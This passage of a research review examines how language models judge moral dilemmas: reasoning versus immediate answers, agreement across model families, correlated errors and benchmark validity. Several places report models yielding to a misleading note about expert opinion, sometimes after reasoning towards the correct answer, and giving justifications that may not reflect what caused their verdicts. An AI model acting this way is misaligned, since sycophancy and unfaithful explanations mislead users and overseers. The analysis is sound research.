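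The researchers also classified 500 chains of thought that ended with the model following a misleading note. In about 82% of the moral cases, the note influenced the argument itself. For example, one model reasoned that staying up late to help a boss is commonly accepted at work, and concluded that it was morally acceptable. In another 16%, the model argued for the correct answer and then gave the one in the note. These results suggest that reasoning made models follow the note more often by adding an argument for the experts' option to the note's bare claim.

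The note may not explain all of the increase, because reasoning can change an answer without any pressure, and the paper doesn't report how often that happened. The chains of thought also came from an instruction in the prompt rather than a developer's reasoning setting, so newer reasoning models may behave differently. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6 didn't shift significantly towards the view a user stated in the conversations that Tennant and colleagues studied.

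### Which setting better represents a model?

A standard correction can't convert immediate judgements into reasoned ones. Adding half a point would better predict Claude Haiku's reasoned responsibility ratings but make the prediction worse for Claude Opus. The effect of reasoning also depends on the question and the context. Reasoning raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's responsibility ratings for missing out on the kidney but made it less willing to give the kidney to the other patient. A note that mostly leaves GPT-4o's immediate answers unchanged can change its answer after it reasons.

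A model's immediate judgement takes the least computation, but it isn't necessarily the most authentic. One argument for treating it as the model's own is that a chain of thought can interfere by adding text that varies between runs, differs greatly in length between models and can repeat a user's claims as if they were reasons. But an immediate judgement also responds to wording and to the earlier conversation, as Fourie and colleagues' experiment with professions showed.

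One argument for treating a model's reasoned judgement as its real view is that most people would do the same for a friend who condemned something at once and took it back after thinking about it. Reasoning also lets a model work through facts that it may not be able to combine in a single pass, such as who knew what about a health risk. However, the friend's second opinion deserves more weight only if good reasons changed the friend's mind. When a chain of thought relies on an unsupported claim about what experts believe, there is no more reason to treat the resulting judgement as the model's view than the immediate one.

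If a model's reasoned judgements were much more stable under changes in wording than its immediate ones, they would be a better measure of whatever standards it has. So far, the evidence for such a difference is weak. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, reasoning raised the share of posts on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept the same verdict across answer formats by only 1.4 percentage points. The reasoning models Himmelreich tested were steady in the lever case, but in the footbridge case o3-mini's share of "yes" answers ranged from 2% to 71%.

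Researchers should choose between the two settings based on what they want to predict, since neither gives a model's "true" view by default. Immediate judgements are better for predicting how a content filter that answers without reasoning will treat a post, while reasoned judgements, ideally collected in the language users speak, are better for predicting the advice of a chatbot that reasons before it replies. To make a claim about the model in general, researchers need both kinds of judgement. They also need to report what share of judgements differ between settings and what share change when the same setting is run twice.

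## What does agreement between models show?

With reasoning off, the five models in Madur's study gave the same verdict on 79 of 100 scenarios. Although five different companies built the models, their verdicts may not be independent. The models may have learned from the same books and websites, received similar post-training or memorised the same philosophy papers. How strong their agreement is as evidence depends partly on which of these explains it.

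### Five explanations and how to test them

A base model is a language model before post-training. Researchers could compare base models, write new scenarios or change one fact in a familiar case. The table shows which test bears on which explanation:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised dilemmas | Models agree more on famous cases than on new ones | Write new scenarios, or change a famous case so that the standard answer no longer fits |
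| Shared training text | Models agree on new scenarios even before post-training, and agree less if they learned from different text | Compare base models, including ones that learned from different languages |
| Similar post-training | Agreement rises during post-training | Measure agreement between base models, then between their post-trained versions |
| Training on other models' outputs | Models share arbitrary habits as well as sensible verdicts | Train one copy of a model on another model's answers and a second copy on people's answers |
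| Sensitivity to the same morally relevant features | Verdicts change together when a relevant fact changes, and stay the same when an irrelevant one does | Write pairs of new scenarios that differ in one fact |

Suppose a researcher adds to the lever case that the trolley will stop by itself before it reaches the five workers. Pulling the lever would then kill one person without saving anyone. A model that still answers "permissible" is probably repeating the textbook answer. If models from every family switch to "impermissible", they have used the new fact. The change has to be one that philosophers haven't already published, because models could also repeat a textbook answer to a known variation, such as the footbridge case.

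Testing base models can't show whether models learned from one another, because chatbot-written text can enter the first stage of training as well as post-training. The table therefore lists a training experiment instead.

Models may be sensitive to morally relevant features even if all the other explanations are also true. A model may have learned from human writing that pain and broken promises matter, and now respond to them in cases nobody has written about. People also learn morality from others, but that doesn't mean they only repeat what they were taught.

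### New scenarios

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers, 66 of which use fixed sets of cases that newer models may have seen in training. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found lower agreement on Reddit posts. This fits the explanation that models agree because they memorised the cases, but the lower agreement could have other causes.

*Language Model Moral Competence*, a literature summary from the MINT lab at the Australian National University, describes a more direct test by Kilov and colleagues (2025). On published scenarios, models generally outperformed people without expert training. On new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people. Success on published scenarios therefore doesn't always carry over to new ones. The test can't establish whether memorisation caused the difference, because the new scenarios were also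 harder to read. It also measured the quality of the models' analysis instead of their agreement.

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid using Reddit posts that models had memorised. They took posts from the second half of 2024, had GPT-4o mini retell them without the forum's language, and then asked it three times whether each retelling came from the forum. They kept only the 7.2% that the model never identified as coming from the forum. These steps reduce the risk of memorisation, but a model could still have learned from a post without recognising where the retelling came from.

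### Before and after post-training

Base models are hard to survey because they continue text instead of answering questions. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that they do poorly on rating scales, and *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) leaves them out because its tests require models that follow instructions consistently.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes a way around this. The researchers gave the base and post-trained versions of OLMo-3 the same unfinished text, which contained a scenario, a list of options and the start of an answer that stopped just before the letter of the chosen option. They then measured each letter's probability under eight orderings of the options. They used this method to study the gap between a model's moral judgements and its choices, which appeared both before and after post-training. The same method could measure agreement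 between model families at each stage.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined models' internal representations rather than their answers, comparing seven base models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families with their post-trained versions. The base models already represented five kinds of moral concern separately, and post-training changed these representations differently across families. *Whose Norms?* (2026) also found that post-training moved families in different directions. Llama became more permissive of personal preferences, as did Qwen to a lesser extent, while DeepSeek and Mistral gave cultural norms more weight.

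These results suggest that the agreement comes from shared training text rather than similar post-training, at least among open models. They also fit the clustering by developer in Kirgis's ratings. However, two models can both represent loyalty and disagree about how much it matters, so the internal evidence doesn't show that the base models would give the same verdicts.

If shared training text contributes to agreement, models trained on different text should agree less. MINT cites a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which English-trained models stressed personal autonomy, while Chinese-trained models stressed family and social cohesion. The models' post-training may also have differed, so we can't attribute this contrast to the training text alone.

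### The same verdict on different grounds

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, August 2026) compared the verdicts and moral grounds that people and models gave. Three people and seven models judged each of 500 items selected from the ETHICS collection. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority human verdict on 88% to 89% of the items. The paper's description of its method doesn't specify a reasoning setting for the models.

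For three of the five item types, the judges also chose grounds from a list. When judges could choose several grounds, the researchers calculated the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of grounds both chose by the number either chose. For example, if one judge chooses harm and dishonesty and another chooses harm and disrespect, the overlap is 1/3. When judges could choose only one ground, the score is the share of matching choices.

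| Grounds | Between people | Between the three leading models | Between people and all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles behind judgements of excuses | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Why an expectation is fair or unfair | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Comparing 89% with 0.24 exaggerates the difference between people and models. The 89% is a model's agreement with a majority, while the 0.24 is its overlap with individual people, who overlap with one another by only 0.27. In every row, people overlap slightly more with other people than with models.

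A better sign that models and people judge on different grounds is that the models differ from people in a consistent direction. One item asks whether the speaker should pay at a toll booth, and the excuse is "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected it, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often (37.9%), and the leading models chose "morally wrong" most often (57.0%).

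The leading models therefore share a habit that people mostly lack. It more likely comes from shared text or similar training than from sensitivity to the relevant features, because the theft of the car isn't what makes the excuse bad.

### Why stated grounds may not be the cause

Like the comments in Kirgis's study, a ground that a model states after its verdict may not have influenced that verdict, especially since several grounds would fit most verdicts. Machidon and colleagues therefore treat the grounds as descriptions of what models express and don't claim that the grounds caused the verdicts.

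According to MINT, Samway and colleagues found that models' chains of thought appealed more to duties, while their explanations after the verdict shifted towards consequences. At least one of the two kinds of explanation must therefore be an incomplete account of how the models reach their verdicts.

None of the papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested whether a model's verdict depended on the justification it gave. Researchers could test this by removing the fact a model cites and asking again in a new conversation. For example, if a model condemns a lie "because it broke a promise", they can delete the promise. A changed verdict would show that the promise mattered, but an unchanged one would be harder to interpret, because the broken promise and something else about the lie might each be enough to make it wrong.

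### Where people disagree

Models may agree with one another on questions that divide people. Russo and colleagues compared ten models from six families with 51,776 human judgements of 1,618 dilemmas, about 32 per dilemma. Each model judged each dilemma as many times as people had, and gave a rationale each time. Some were reasoning models, so the results include answers given with reasoning on and with it off. For each dilemma, they measured the difference between the percentage of people who judged the act acceptable and the percentage of times a model did.

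The difference averaged 0.25 for GPT models and 0.28 for Claude models. It was small where nearly everyone agreed, but rose to about 0.34 for GPT models where people were evenly split. In those cases, even the best models often kept giving one verdict, usually "acceptable".

Some of this rise comes from how the difference is measured. A model that always gives the majority's verdict differs from people by 0.05 when they split 95 to 5, and by 0.50 when they split 50 to 50. One person who answered the same question 32 times would show the same pattern. A poor match on divisive dilemmas is therefore a fault only if a model is supposed to represent the range of opinion rather than have a view.

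The mixed panel is better evidence of whether model families agree. When Russo and colleagues drew the answers from all ten models, the average difference fell only to 0.22, so adding other developers' models recovered little of the variety in human opinion.

The models' rationales also drew on a narrower range of values than people's did. Ten values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values that models mentioned, while people's ten most common values made up 35.2% of theirs. Prompts that supplied values from human rationales widened the models' range, so the narrowness seems to be a default that prompting can change.

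### Do test scores predict behaviour?

Models that give similar answers to a moral questionnaire may not behave similarly elsewhere. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (October 2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Most have no hidden chain of thought, but the two Gemini 2.5 models can produce one. The researchers compared the scores with the models' behaviour in realistic tasks, which for morality meant giving advice on dilemmas such as whether to report a colleague's poor work.

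The correlations were weakly positive or negative. Some models with low sexism scores wrote reference letters that relied more on gender stereotypes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but praised a female candidate's "warm and generous spirit".

This is a good reason not to use a score to predict behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the questionnaires measure nothing. The comparison with behaviour covered 16 models, so even if the observed correlation were zero, the true one could be anywhere from about -0.5 to 0.5. Reversing the answer options also changed many answers, and unreliable scores can't predict anything well. If models barely differ in their moral views, their ranking mostly reflects random variation, which would weaken the correlation even if the test were sound.

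The questionnaires measure how far a model agrees with general statements, and this can also be a poor predictor of how wrong it rates particular acts. MINT reports that GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's answers to a general moral questionnaire explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in their judgements of concrete vignettes, compared with 17% to 38% for people.

### Can agreement be evidence of correctness?

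Agreement doesn't make a judgement correct. Models trained only on texts from a society that accepted slavery would probably agree that slavery was permissible, and adding more such models would make the agreement look stronger without making the judgement any better justified.

The reply is that agreement counts as evidence when judges err independently. Suppose five judges each give the correct two-way verdict 70% of the time, whichever verdict is correct, and both verdicts are equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent and all five agree, the probability that they are right is:

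0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) ≈ 0.99

If they always make the same errors, it is still only 0.70.

Most real cases lie in between. Let r be the average correlation between two judges' errors, and n the number of judges. Correlation multiplies the variance of their average error by 1 + (n − 1)r, so n judges carry the weight of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With five judges and r = 0.5, the formula gives 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 5/3, or about 1.7. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. The formula measures how precise the judges' average is, not how often their majority will be right.

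Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. The models answered in one word whether a sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority answer from 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% that independence would predict. Errors correlated almost as strongly between families as within them, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini. Asking for a chain of thought made the models less independent, raising the average correlation to 0.456.

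Newer models may share even more errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 models with independent errors. On a safety dataset, accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

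Hossain and colleagues couldn't identify why models make similar errors. They trained three small models on preferences to see whether this made their errors more alike, and the correlation between errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. This is only weak evidence against similar post-training as the explanation, because the training was brief and used only one method.

### Why r is hard to estimate for moral questions

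These studies could calculate r because they had an answer key. Agreement between models can't replace an answer key, since two models agree both when they are right and when they share an error. Madur's alpha therefore can't serve as r in the formula.

Suppose two models give the same verdict on 80 of 100 acts, and each is wrong about ten of the other 20. If all the shared verdicts are correct, each model has made ten errors, none in common, and r is −0.11. If 20 of the shared verdicts are wrong, each has made 30 errors, 20 of them in common:

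r = (0.20 − 0.30²) / (0.30 × 0.70) ≈ 0.52

The models' verdicts are identical in both cases. Only the answer key has changed.

Researchers could use majority human opinion as the answer key, but r would then measure whether models depart from the majority together. Either the models or the majority could be wrong in those cases. Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, and that combining their judgements can produce an inconsistent set. Models cannot make correlated errors on a question that has no correct answer.

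Using only acts that nearly everyone condemns would avoid the dispute, but models make few errors about those acts, and the resulting r may not apply to harder cases. Another model can't supply the answer key either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used as judges marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake themselves, and especially overrated models from their own provider.

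### Do verdict tests miss moral competence?

Snoswell and colleagues found that 68 of the 69 papers they reviewed test models' verdicts, and 52 compare them with a reference standard such as crowd workers' answers. Only three test whether a model notices that it needs more information. They would rather test whether a model is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range and that it justifies them well, treats similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes. Claude was the only model to disagree about inheritance tax in Madur's study, but by this standard that needn't count against Claude or the other models.

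Zhu and Lazar test a different sceptical claim, that models are poor at moral reasoning. For the MoReBench benchmark, philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover, and even strong models' essays covered only about 60% to 75% of them. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write these lists themselves. On 100 dilemmas, lists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro included 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, while their essays covered 68% to 72%.

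This is good evidence that a model can leave a consideration out of an essay even when it is able to identify it. But the task isn't demanding, since four small models also covered 81% to 86%, and longer lists tend to cover more points. The similar results across model families and sizes fit the idea that models acquire much of their moral knowledge before post-training.

Zhu and Lazar also had GPT-5.4 rewrite the 44% of the philosophers' criteria that it classified as too specific, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro check the changes. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. This increase is weaker evidence for their view, because more general criteria are easier to meet and models selected which ones to relax.

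Zhu and Lazar limit their conclusion to structured dilemmas. They accept that a model could do well on these and still fail when it has to work out for itself what matters. Snoswell and colleagues propose testing this with unedited material, such as the full record of an AI agent's work. If models from different families picked out the same moral problems in such a record without a question pointing to them, it would be hard to explain their agreement by textbook answers or the wording of the question.
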